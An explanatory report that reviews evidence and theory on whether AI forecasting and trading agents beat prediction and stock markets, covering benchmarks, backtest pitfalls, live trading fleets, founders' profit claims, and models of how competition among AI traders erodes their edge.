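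A model could pick the right outcome more often than not and still lose money, because its return also depended on the prices it paid. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right 58% of the time and lost 17.8%, while Arcee's Trinity-Large was right only 43% of the time and lost 9.2%. The test also sized bets by the model's confidence rather than by how far its estimate was above the price, so good forecasts could still have led to poor bets.

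*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, July 2026) reports that every agent lost money on one leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, although several were more accurate than the market. It also proves that, if the market is liquid enough, a forecaster who beats it on any of the standard accuracy scores can always turn that advantage into an expected profit by choosing bets to match the score.

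For the Brier score, the matching rule is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. Let q be the price, p the forecast and t the true probability. A trader who buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets the other way if p is below q, has an expected profit before costs of

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's improvement on the market's expected Brier score. The last term is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative, so a forecaster who is more accurate than the price always has a positive expected profit. A less accurate forecaster sometimes does too, as in Gu and colleagues' example of a 90% forecast, a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%. The forecast is further from the true chance than the price is, but the forecaster is right that the price is too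 low. The formula gives an expected profit of −0.08 + 0.16, or 8 cents.

Gu and colleagues also ran an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 with real money on Kalshi. Excluding extreme results, it returned 24.2% over 26 trading days. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility of the return, was 3.35. That would be excellent for a hedge fund over several years, but 26 days is very short. If the ratio is annualized, as is usual, the gain was only about one standard error above zero. Gu and colleagues call the results preliminary, and one of them works for Kalshi's research arm.

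Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% in Prediction Arena. If the two agents used similar models, the choice of markets, the betting rule or luck made a difference of more than 50 percentage points, so neither result is strong evidence about the model alone.

### How a stock-market test can invent an edge

Researchers can't wait years for each new model to trade, so they often use backtests, which replay past prices and let an agent trade as if it didn't know what came next. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to measure how such tests go wrong.

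The most striking error is in the timing of news. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 16:00, the company announces excellent results at 16:05, and the share opens at $104 the next morning. A backtest that matches news to prices by date pairs the announcement with the $100 close, so the agent can read the news and then buy at $100, which no real trader could have done.

Wang tested a simple trading rule on data from 2026. The rule bought a share for a day after a headline reported that the company had beaten expectations or raised its outlook, and bet against the share after a disappointing result or a cut in the outlook. When the test matched headlines to prices only by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When the rule instead traded at the first opening price after each headline was published, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came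 from the 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103 basis points in the first test, which wrongly used prices that were no longer available, and lost 8.3 in the second. The other trades in the first test lost money on average, so its entire profit came from this error.

This error can be hard to catch. Wang planted leaks of future information in recorded runs, then tested for them by replacing all prices and headlines after a certain day with random ones. If that changed anything the agent had seen before that day, future information had leaked. Wang first ran the check on fixed days, and it missed every leak in the 2026 data that lasted only a day, because the agents made decisions once a week and never on those days. After Wang moved the check to the agents' decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

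A model may also remember the test period from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. A model could therefore do well in a 2022 backtest by recalling price movements instead of predicting them. That apparently didn't happen here, since showing the model the companies' names did not improve its forecasts, and agents that saw real names and dates mostly held more shares.

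The third problem is chance in the model's own answers. Returns from two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A developer could run one agent ten times in an afternoon and publish only the best run. If the results follow a normal distribution, that run would overstate the agent's typical return by about seven points. Judging fund managers by the few with the longest winning streaks creates the same problem.

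### Beta without alpha

Wang ran six models through three periods: the rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agents could buy shares in any of 56 large American companies. Once a week they received prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per company. Their orders went through at the next morning's price, with realistic costs.

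None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha after Wang subtracted the returns from exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Wang also added up the sizes of the exposure and alpha parts of each return, ignoring whether they were gains or losses. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the total.

A single run could easily have missed a real edge. Its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of around 14% would have been statistically significant, and most fund managers would be happy with much less. The average alpha over all the runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. As a group, the agents had no meaningful alpha, even though two of the three periods came before every model's training cutoff, so memory of those periods could have helped them.

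Wang also compared the agents' 9,101 buying and selling decisions with random choices from the same industry on the same day. The agents' average decision ranked at the 54th percentile of the random choices, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill. The shares they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days. They timed the 2020 crash badly. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

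News did not help the agents. All five models that traded regularly favored companies with good news, but two models tested without headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, earned about as much as they had with the right ones. Prices had probably already moved by the time the agents could trade on a headline.

This is strong evidence against one kind of agent but weak evidence about AI trading in general. Wang tested models ranging from a very small one with 3 billion parameters to mid-size commercial ones, but not the strongest available. The agents made one decision a week and did not search for anything themselves. They traded only the largest American companies, where they faced the most competition. Wang says that an agent with its own data or a proven signal is a different kind of system.

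### Thousands of accounts trading cryptocurrency

A much larger record comes from two fleets of trading agents that DX Research Group, a laboratory, built and ran for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The laboratory had an incentive to present its agents well, which makes its unflattering results more believable.

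In the first fleet, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts. Copies of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, traded twelve memecoins, joke currencies with little purpose except speculation, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. Users nevertheless withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the larger accounts must have lost much less, or their owners must have withdrawn earlier.

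Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling cost about 4.5%. A trader with no skill who did this 15 times with their whole account would lose half of it to fees. The result shows that the model had no edge large enough to overcome these fees, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the model had a smaller one.

The second fleet is more informative because its fees were far lower. From June to August 2026, more than 500 agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, never expire and let traders bet with borrowed money. By late July the agents had lost $217,000 with fees set at a common rate, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Most of this money was simulated. The simulation left out the effect of the agents' trades on prices and some of the costs of holding positions, so the agents would probably have done worse in real trading.

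Barton and colleagues compared the agents with about 2,000 people trading on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the people on 50%. The comparison covers only a short period, and it is a little unfair to the agents because the people came from the exchange's leaderboard. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the people did, so the market's direction may explain part of the gap.

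The agents managed risk badly. They typically bet with five times their own money, however volatile the asset was. About half of the positions that were up at least 3% at some point in their first day closed at a loss. Automatically closing each position after a fixed gain or loss would have improved the result by 39 basis points per position. But none of the 16 such rules that Barton and colleagues tested would have made the fleet profitable, so closing positions at the wrong time was not the only problem.

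The researchers also replayed 416 recorded situations with three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a frontier model of 2026. The three made equally good decisions, within the margin of error, although Claude cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. That suggests a stronger model would not have improved the fleet's results. But greater ability helps only if the available information contains something useful, and these situations may have contained little that anyone could use to predict prices a few hours ahead.

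### The founders' profits

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports two conversations that suggest otherwise. The founder of Preseen, whose system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, told him that it had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Someone from FutureSearch, another forecasting company, said that they were beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares so that its returns depend little on the overall market. The same person said that they had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both people, but says that the stock-market result could be luck.

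The Kalshi gain is about 57,000-fold, and luck is a poor explanation for it. Someone who makes only fairly priced bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, however much they stake on each bet. Fair bets keep the average outcome at $35, and a higher chance would push it above that. Fees make the chance smaller. If tens of thousands of people had tried this, one might have succeeded by luck, but it would be surprising if that person also ran one of the best forecasting systems in the world.

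The gain also doesn't require an implausibly large edge. Multiplying money by 57,000 in seven months takes growth of a little over 5% a day. With a 14-cent edge and a 2-cent cost on 50-cent contracts, a trader following Kelly's rule would need about 370 successive bets, fewer than two a day. With an 8-cent edge, they would need about seven a day. Money can't keep compounding this fast once the stakes become large, but Alexander says AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person would need hours to research each one. At an average profit of $1,000 per market, 200 markets a week would bring in $2 million in ten weeks.

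The main doubt is whether the story is complete. If the founder added money along the way, the gain was much less than 57,000-fold. If other accounts failed, the successful one is less impressive, although luck would have less than a 2% chance of producing it even with a thousand failed attempts. Some of the profit may also have come from reacting faster than other traders rather than predicting better.

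The FutureSearch claim is harder to judge because it lacks a time period and a measure of risk. The stock market is also the wrong benchmark for a portfolio with no exposure to it. Investors would normally compare such a portfolio with cash. If the portfolio's volatility were 20% a year, it would beat cash by 25 points through luck alone in about one year out of ten. Doing similarly well on three separate markets is better evidence, provided the company did not try others and leave them out.

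These profits are consistent with the finding that AI and the best human forecasters are about equal. Alexander suggests that the best people can probably beat these markets too, and that AI can do the same work on far more questions. He also thinks AI may be especially good at finance, since Preseen's system beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions.

Still, $2 million is not evidence that AI could earn billions this way. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

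### A missing edge or a hidden one

The published record is likely to understate what the best systems earn. Traders with a real edge have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity attracts competitors, and the researchers who publish benchmarks usually have no trading profits to protect. The founders' stories are biased toward overstating earnings, because their companies benefit from a reputation for good forecasting and a founder whose system had lost money would have been less likely to tell a well-known blogger about it.

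The specialised systems also do much more work than the general models. In PolyBench, the most expensive model cost $11.50 to run on all 5,097 usable markets, or about a fifth of a cent per market. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 for one answer from its system, which cited 212 sources. General models that lose money when given a few headlines might do much better with that much research.

Another benchmark in which general models lose money would not help much, since we would expect that result whether or not better systems exist. A more useful test would give a general model and a specialised system the same money, markets, betting rule and start date. If only the specialised system made money, its edge would probably come from the research around the model. If neither did, we would have less reason to believe that systems like the one tested are making hidden profits.

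Such a test needs many more bets than most existing tests have included. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. A calibrated forecaster with that advantage would typically disagree with the price by 14 percentage points, which is as large as Alexander's most cautious guess for the best possible AI. Prediction Arena had about 117 settled Kalshi bets per model, most of them about the weather, so it could have missed even an edge of that size.

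A company could prove its skill without revealing its trades in advance. In the system Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built, a forecaster first publishes a code that is computed from its predictions but reveals nothing about them. After the deadline it publishes the predictions, and anyone can check that they match the code. A company that did this for a few hundred questions, chosen before the results were known, would provide much better evidence than a story about one account. It would still reveal afterwards where it had found mistakes in the prices, so a company that earns more from trading than from selling forecasts might refuse.

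Outside researchers could also look for hidden winners without anyone's cooperation, because Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain. They could pick the most profitable accounts from one half of a year and see how those accounts did in the next. If the accounts had succeeded by luck, they would do no better than others that trade in the same way. Barton and colleagues tried a similar test on their second fleet and found a correlation of only 0.018 between agents' rankings in one period and the next. If a group of accounts on a whole exchange kept winning, that would show that somebody has an edge. Researchers would then have to work out which accounts belonged to AI systems, and whether they won by forecasting or in some other way.

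## How competition wears an advantage away

The founder of Preseen said he could not repeat his gain on Kalshi because rivals with similar systems had arrived. Economic theory predicts that when anyone can buy a piece of information, competition will reduce the profit from it to roughly what the information costs. Data on stock-market strategies show how much of a strategy's profit disappears once others learn of it. But one hedge fund has apparently kept a large advantage for more than thirty years.

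### Why some profit has to remain

If prices already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody could earn back the cost of doing it. People would then stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting its findings. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market that settles between these extremes.

In the model, a share eventually pays u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, which might be the state of the company's order book, but nobody can learn ε beforehand. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price may mean that informed traders have had good news, or just that few shares are for sale. Because the supply of shares varies randomly, uninformed traders can't work out θ exactly from the price.

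When few traders pay c to learn θ, the uninformed can infer little about θ from the price, so the informed have a large advantage. As more traders pay, their orders move the price closer to what θ implies, and the uninformed learn more for free. Each informed trader also has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The gain from being informed falls until it equals c, and then the share of informed traders stops changing.

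If P is the price and a measures how much traders dislike risk, this happens when

e^(ac) × √(Var(u|θ)/Var(u|P)) = 1.

Var(u|θ) is the variance of the payoff for someone who knows θ, and Var(u|P) is its variance for someone who knows only the price. The condition can be rearranged as

c = (1/2a) × ln(Var(u|P)/Var(u|θ)).

The right-hand side is how much a trader would pay to reduce their uncertainty from the second level to the first. If ac is 0.1, for example, uninformed traders must face 22% more variance than informed ones. If the difference were smaller, research would not be worth its cost, and some traders would stop paying for it.

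Without noise, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone traded on θ, the price would reveal it exactly, so each informed trader could stop paying for research and learn θ from the price. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing about θ, and the first trader to pay for research again would profit.

Adding noise raises informed traders' profits at first, but the extra profit attracts more of them. In the model, they enter until the price is exactly as informative as before, and each informed trader ends up no richer. Noise traders can therefore provide a lasting profit above the cost of research only if something stops others from becoming informed.

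### What happens when information gets cheaper

Let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so that a high n means much of the payoff is predictable. The share of the variation in θ that the price reveals is

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Suppose n is 1, ac starts at 0.1, and there is just enough noise for 20% of traders to buy the information at first. Reducing the cost then has these effects.

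| Cost of information | Share of θ's variation revealed by the price | Traders who buy the information |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 78% | 20% |
| Half | 89% | 31% |
| One tenth | 98% | 74% |
| One twentieth | 99% | 100% |

When information costs a tenth as much, being informed is worth only a tenth as much, because the price already reflects almost all of that information. In the last row, everyone has the same information, so traders have no differences of belief to trade on.

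If the cost of research falls to a tenth for only one small trader, the others still pay the original price, so being informed is worth as much as before. That trader keeps nine tenths of this value as a rent, meaning income that competition does not remove.

A trader with better information could earn far more. Suppose a superhuman forecaster could, at the original cost, also predict half of the variance that everyone else treats as unpredictable. By the same formula, its information would be worth about 4.5 times what θ is worth to an ordinary informed trader. Intelligence can therefore earn a large profit when only one trader has it, but it mostly improves prices when everyone can buy it cheaply.

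This calculation assumes that the trader is too small to move the price. A large trader's own orders move the price, which limits the rent. *Liquidity and the strategic value of information* (Kadan and Manela, 2025) builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which only one trader is informed. The value of that trader's information depends on the ratio of uncertainty about the asset's worth to the price impact of orders.

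Newer work suggests that cheap AI would improve prices in some ways and worsen them in others. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) simulated markets in which neural networks learned from past prices and then traded. As more traders adopted the stronger networks, the benefit of upgrading to one fell by 44%. Prices became more useful to observers with weak forecasting tools, because they now contained analysis those observers couldn't do themselves. But they became less useful to observers with strong tools, because traders who could infer more from public records relied less on their own private observations, so less private information reached the price.

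Real markets show some evidence of a similar shift. *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) finds that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices then become more informative about near-term earnings and less so about the long term. An advantage in forecasting next quarter's profits may therefore disappear sooner than one in judging where a company will be in ten years.

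### Free data that is expensive to use

Public information can be costly to use because someone has to analyse it. DeHaan and colleagues tried to measure how much the managers of American mutual funds missed by not analysing it, by having an AI analyst adjust the funds' past portfolios.

The AI analyst described in CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) was a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the researchers retrained it every year. Each quarter it sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance, replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares from better groups, and moved money from the worst holdings into an index fund. Walsh reports that it changed about half of the holdings each quarter. It started each quarter from the fund's actual holdings, so its gains did not compound.

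Singapore Management University's *The Trading Value of Public Information* announces a talk by deHaan on what is apparently a revised version of the study. In this version, the analyst beats 90% of the managers. The analyst's gain over the managers falls from the original $17.1 million a quarter to $12.7 million, which is still about five times the $2.6 million the managers achieved themselves.

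DeHaan's explanation is that information can be expensive to use even when the data are free. Walsh says any investment firm could have done the same work before modern AI by hiring enough analysts. That is doubtful for the 1990s, because the statistician Leo Breiman did not publish the random forest method until 2001. Analysts might still have found some of the same patterns with other methods.

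Noh thinks much of the advantage would disappear if every investor had the tool, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts. The simulation could not test this, because historical prices don't respond to simulated trades. If thousands of funds had really tried to buy the same shares, they would have pushed up the prices. By Sharpe's arithmetic, they could all have gained that much only if other investors had lost as much.

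### What happens after a strategy becomes public

Academic journals provide a better test of what happens when everyone has the same tool. When researchers publish a variable that predicts share returns, any trader can use it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 such variables from 80 studies. For most variables, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest.

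The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods the original researchers studied. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication. These percentages come from comparing each portfolio with its own earlier returns.

Returns between the end of a study's data and its publication help to separate the effect of luck from the effect of traders learning about the research. Researchers test many variables, and some appear to predict returns by chance. Those chance results should disappear in new data, even if nobody trades on them. This period averaged 56 months, and few traders would have known about the variable then. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to luck. The true figure may be lower, because some traders probably learned of the research early and had already started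 to reduce the returns by trading on it.

Returns fell by another 32 points after publication, most likely because traders learned of the mispricing and traded against it. Neither luck nor risk explains this drop, since investors who earn a higher return for bearing a risk should still demand it after reading about it. The 32 points are therefore a minimum estimate of the effect of traders learning about the mispricing.

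Other results support this explanation. After publication, people traded the shares in these portfolios more, and bets against the shares with the worst predicted returns increased relative to bets against those with the best. Less of the return remained among shares that were cheap and safe to trade. Returns also fell most for the variables that had originally looked best. This is weaker evidence, because the best results in any set are the most likely to be partly luck.

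In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) compared the results of about 200 published strategies across all shares with their results among the larger companies that make up 90% of the market's value. About 42% of the original return remained after publication, but much of it was unavailable to large investors.

| Median return per month | All shares | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
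| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Among all shares, about 40% of the earlier return remained after 2005, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. Among larger companies, only about 27% remained, and even small trading costs would have wiped out what was left.

Chen and Welch also checked whether the best surviving strategies were just lucky. They divided each strategy's average return by its standard error to get a t-statistic. If every strategy had a true return of zero, luck alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. Among larger companies since 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflected real differences between strategies. The best strategy had earned 0.66% a month, but after an adjustment for luck its estimated return was 0.06% a month.

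These results concern strategies that use one variable at a time. Some studies report that machine learning can still profit by combining variables, but Chen and Welch cite evidence that such combinations have earned no more than 0.2% a month after costs since 2005. The AI analyst's results look much better, but they are thirty-year averages and could hide a similar decline.

### Whether computers and language models speed up the decay

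Publication is only one reason strategies stop working. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a post on the blog Systematically Biased, shows that several kinds of strategy weakened sharply in the early 2000s, when computing became cheap and trading costs fell. One was pairs trading, which bets that two shares that usually move together will converge again after they separate. Profits also declined from around 2004 in a test that searched 136,000 possible strategies and traded on the best, although journals can have published only a tiny fraction of those strategies. That suggests traders were finding patterns with their own computers as well as reading about them.

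It is harder to show that language models have sped up the process. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 label news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company, then simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The strategy earned 0.34% a day before costs, with most of the opportunity in small companies and after bad news. The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, gives the strategy's Sharpe ratio in each period.

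| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that traders' use of language models made prices more efficient. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so almost all of the largest drop in the table came before most traders could have used it. The later declines could be chance. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, which is roughly the difference between 2022 and 2023. The simple news rule lost money in Wang's 2026 data, which fits a continuing decline, but it traded only large companies, where this strategy had always been weakest.

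*Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a similar decline for TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google. The model's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. It was retrained every week on the latest twelve months of data, so the decline was not simply due to an outdated model. The paper suggests that the market was absorbing the model's signals, but the decline did not speed up when Google released the model to the public, so something else that changed gradually could have caused it. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out more generally that falling returns alone cannot show that too many investors are using a strategy.

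*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, reports that an AI agent's predictions earned persistent daily alpha in 2025 and 2026. The paper appeared in January 2026, so its record can't be much longer than a year and may reflect a new advantage that rivals had not yet copied.

Meng and Chen (2026) give a much more precise estimate in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*. They put the half-life of a trading signal, the time in which its profit falls by half, at 18 months with current use of AI, down from five to seven years. But this figure comes from a model that assumes 70% of institutions use AI and that their signals are strongly correlated. The paper's supporting data are also simulated.

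The model can still illustrate the effect of faster decay. Suppose a firm discovers enough new signals each year to add $1 million to its annual profit. If the signals have a half-life of 58 months, Meng and Chen's starting assumption for the period before AI, the firm's profit levels off at about $7 million a year. With a half-life of 18 months, it levels off at about $2.2 million. The firm would need to make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast to get back to $7 million.

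The Systematically Biased post predicts that AI will speed up both discovery and the rate at which discoveries lose their value. If all firms' research speeds up equally, none of them gains much. A firm whose AI does research much faster than its rivals' could have a lasting advantage, even though each of its discoveries soon becomes worthless.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies may be an example of such a firm. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the firm's main fund, Medallion, averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing year on that measure. The professor, Bradford Cornell, calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018, a compound return of 63.3% a year. Perfect market timing would have returned 39.8% a year.

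Of Dollars And Data extends the record to 2021 and gives compound returns of 62% before fees and 37% after. The gap is large because the fund charges 5% of assets and 44% of profits (Duprey, 2026, *The Greatest Fund Ever?*).

These accounts do not independently confirm one another, because their figures to 2018 come from Zuckerman's 2019 book on the firm. PWL Capital (2020) notes that Renaissance's employees are legally bound to secrecy. If the figures are roughly right, though, luck is not a plausible explanation. Even a fund with a three-in-four chance of a gain each year would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of gaining 31 years in a row, and Medallion's gains were also enormous.

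Borrowing explains part of the size of the returns. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, says that people overlook how much cheap borrowed money the fund used. A fund that holds $10 of shares for every dollar of its own capital needs to earn only 6.6% on the shares to make 66% on its capital, before interest. In 2014, a US Senate subcommittee concluded that more than a dozen hedge funds, including Renaissance, had misused contracts called basket options to avoid taxes and limits on borrowing, as Byrnes (2014) reports in *Abuse of Structured Financial Products*. Borrowing also multiplies losses, so it can't explain how the fund avoided a losing year. Zuckerman argues that lenders lent so much because the returns were so consistent.

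Medallion's advantage has lasted, but it has not grown without limit. *A life's rich tapestry*, The Economist's review of Zuckerman's book, reports that the fund had earned about $100 billion in trading profits since 1988, mostly for its employees, or about $3.2 billion a year. At an average return of 66%, the fund would typically have had about $5 billion of capital, though probably less in the early years and more later. If $5 billion had compounded at 63.3% a year, it would have become about $1.8 trillion in twelve years, so the fund must have paid out most of its profits. Zuckerman lists "a willingness to cap the fund" among the reasons for its success.

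Renaissance's other funds support the idea that size was the constraint. They take money from outside investors, and a commentator quoted by The 7 Circles calls their results nothing out of the ordinary. If the firm could have earned Medallion's returns on much more money, it would have had little reason to run these other funds.

Secrecy probably helped the advantage last, since nobody could copy Medallion's signals from a journal. But rivals could still find the same patterns themselves, and many kinds of strategy weakened during these decades, so Renaissance probably had to keep replacing its signals. Its record is good evidence that a group of very able people can stay ahead of competitors for decades, but not that any particular discovery will stay profitable that long.

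A superhuman AI could earn more than $3.2 billion a year. Under the square-root law of price impact, a trader with twice Medallion's edge on the same trades would make eight times the profit, or about $26 billion a year. But other traders would have to lose that money every year, which would give them a strong reason to change how they trade or to stop trading.

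## What happens when many traders use AI

Traders who keep losing to a better AI can respond by buying one of their own. If the new AIs learn from the same data, they will tend to make the same trades, and each one will earn less. They might also share mistakes that a better AI could exploit. But they might instead learn to trade so cautiously that they all stay profitable. Economists have begun to model these possibilities, mostly with algorithms far simpler than the AI systems of 2026.

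### AIs that learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which people research companies and AIs do not. In each period, everyone trades an asset whose value is not yet known. Each person has a private estimate of that value, which contains some error. The AIs see only the price, which depends partly on random orders from noise traders.

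Some of the people are naive, meaning they use their own estimates correctly but ignore what the price implies about everyone else's. Others are strategic and use both their own estimates and the price. The most sophisticated of these also work out how everyone else, including the AIs, will trade.

The AIs start with no theory of the market and learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each one tries rules for how much to buy or sell at each price, tracks how profitable each rule has been, and uses the more profitable ones more often.

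The AIs converge on the same trading rule no matter how differently they start, provided they experiment enough and their combined trades don't affect each rule's profit too strongly. The rule is to trade in proportion to E[v|p] − p, which is the best estimate of the asset's value given its price, minus that price. Suppose the asset turns out to be worth $101 on average when its price is $102. Every AI learns to sell at $102. Dou and colleagues call this convergence algorithmic herding. The AIs don't need to communicate, because there is one best way to use the price and each of them finds it.

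As the number of AIs grows, the profit per AI falls towards zero. When they all sell at $102, they push the price towards $101, where there is nothing left to gain. If the strategic people are fully rational, the profit per AI in the model is proportional to 1/(H + A)², where H is the number of people and A the number of AIs. Each AI earns a quarter of what the first one earned when there are as many AIs as people, and a hundredth when there are nine times as many. The AIs' combined profit is highest when the two groups are equal in size, and it shrinks as more AIs join beyond that point.

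Fully strategic people always earn more than the AIs. If a trader makes the best use of the price and any other information they have, their expected profit after trading costs is

(M − T)/(2γ).

M is the expected squared difference between the price and v, T is the expected squared error of the trader's best estimate of v, and γ measures how steeply trading costs rise with order size. A strategic person has a lower T than an AI because both know the price, but only the person has also done some research.

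The AIs beat naive people only when there is little noise trading and private estimates are neither very good nor very bad. If the estimates are very accurate, naive people earn more from their research than an AI earns from what it infers from the price. If the estimates are very poor, the price contains too little information for an AI to learn from. When there is enough noise trading, naive people beat the AIs however accurate their estimates are.

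The model's equations give the profits below when 30% of traders are naive, 30% are fully strategic and 40% are AIs. The typical error in a private estimate is as large as the typical variation in v, and noise is measured on the same scale.

| Trader | Profit with noise of 0.2 | Profit with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully strategic person | 0.061 | 0.231 |
| Naive person | −0.043 | 0.197 |
| AI | 0.0001 | 0.066 |

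With little noise, the AIs come out ahead of naive people only because naive people lose money. The AIs themselves earn almost nothing.

### If the AI also does research

The AIs in this model lack most of what would make a real AI useful to a trader. They do no research, have no model of the world, and are each too small to move the price. Dou and colleagues chose these assumptions to isolate skill at learning from prices. Since the AIs already use the price as well as possible, more intelligence would not help them without more information. The theorems therefore put a limit on what anyone can earn by learning from prices alone, but we can infer little from them about a system that can read every company filing.

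If one AI in the low-noise market could also research companies as well as people do, its profit would rise from 0.0001 to 0.061, the same as a strategic person's. If its research halved the typical error, it would earn about 0.129, more than twice as much as the best human traders. Strategic people would then no longer always win, and AI's advantage over naive people would no longer be limited to a narrow range.

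The crowding result still holds. If many AIs do equally good research, their orders push the price towards the value their research implies, and the profit per AI again falls towards zero. Herding would persist only in part, because AIs with the same information would still trade alike, but AIs that had found different facts would not.

Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, said that people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases. That depends on people knowing things that AIs can't find out. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a CFA Institute report, gives examples such as investors' relationships with the people who offer them deals, and the terms of private loans, which rarely appear in public text. These advantages matter less in trading shares of large public companies, where most of the relevant information is available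 to anyone who can process it.

### Whether different AIs make the same mistakes

Real trading systems could make similar trades even if they do a lot of research, because many of them may run on the same few language models. Developers train these models on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If the same is true of forecasting, better models will not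 necessarily make the forecasts in a market more varied.

Random guessing is a low baseline, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models may agree a lot because they all get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so how excessive their agreement seems depends on how much one expected.

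The evidence that AI models make similar forecasts is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were in effect a single forecaster with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen, two forecasters who each pick a random percentage between 0 and 100 will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 is therefore not good evidence that the models make similar forecasts.

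A simpler result from the same study is more convincing. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Traders who relied on any of them would have tended to pay too much for "yes" contracts.

If AI traders shared the same errors, a better AI would have more to exploit. Suppose ten AIs set a market's price at the average of their estimates, and each estimate is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the price is typically off by about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the price is typically off by about 7 points, and a trader who avoids the shared error has more than twice the edge they would have if the errors were unrelated.

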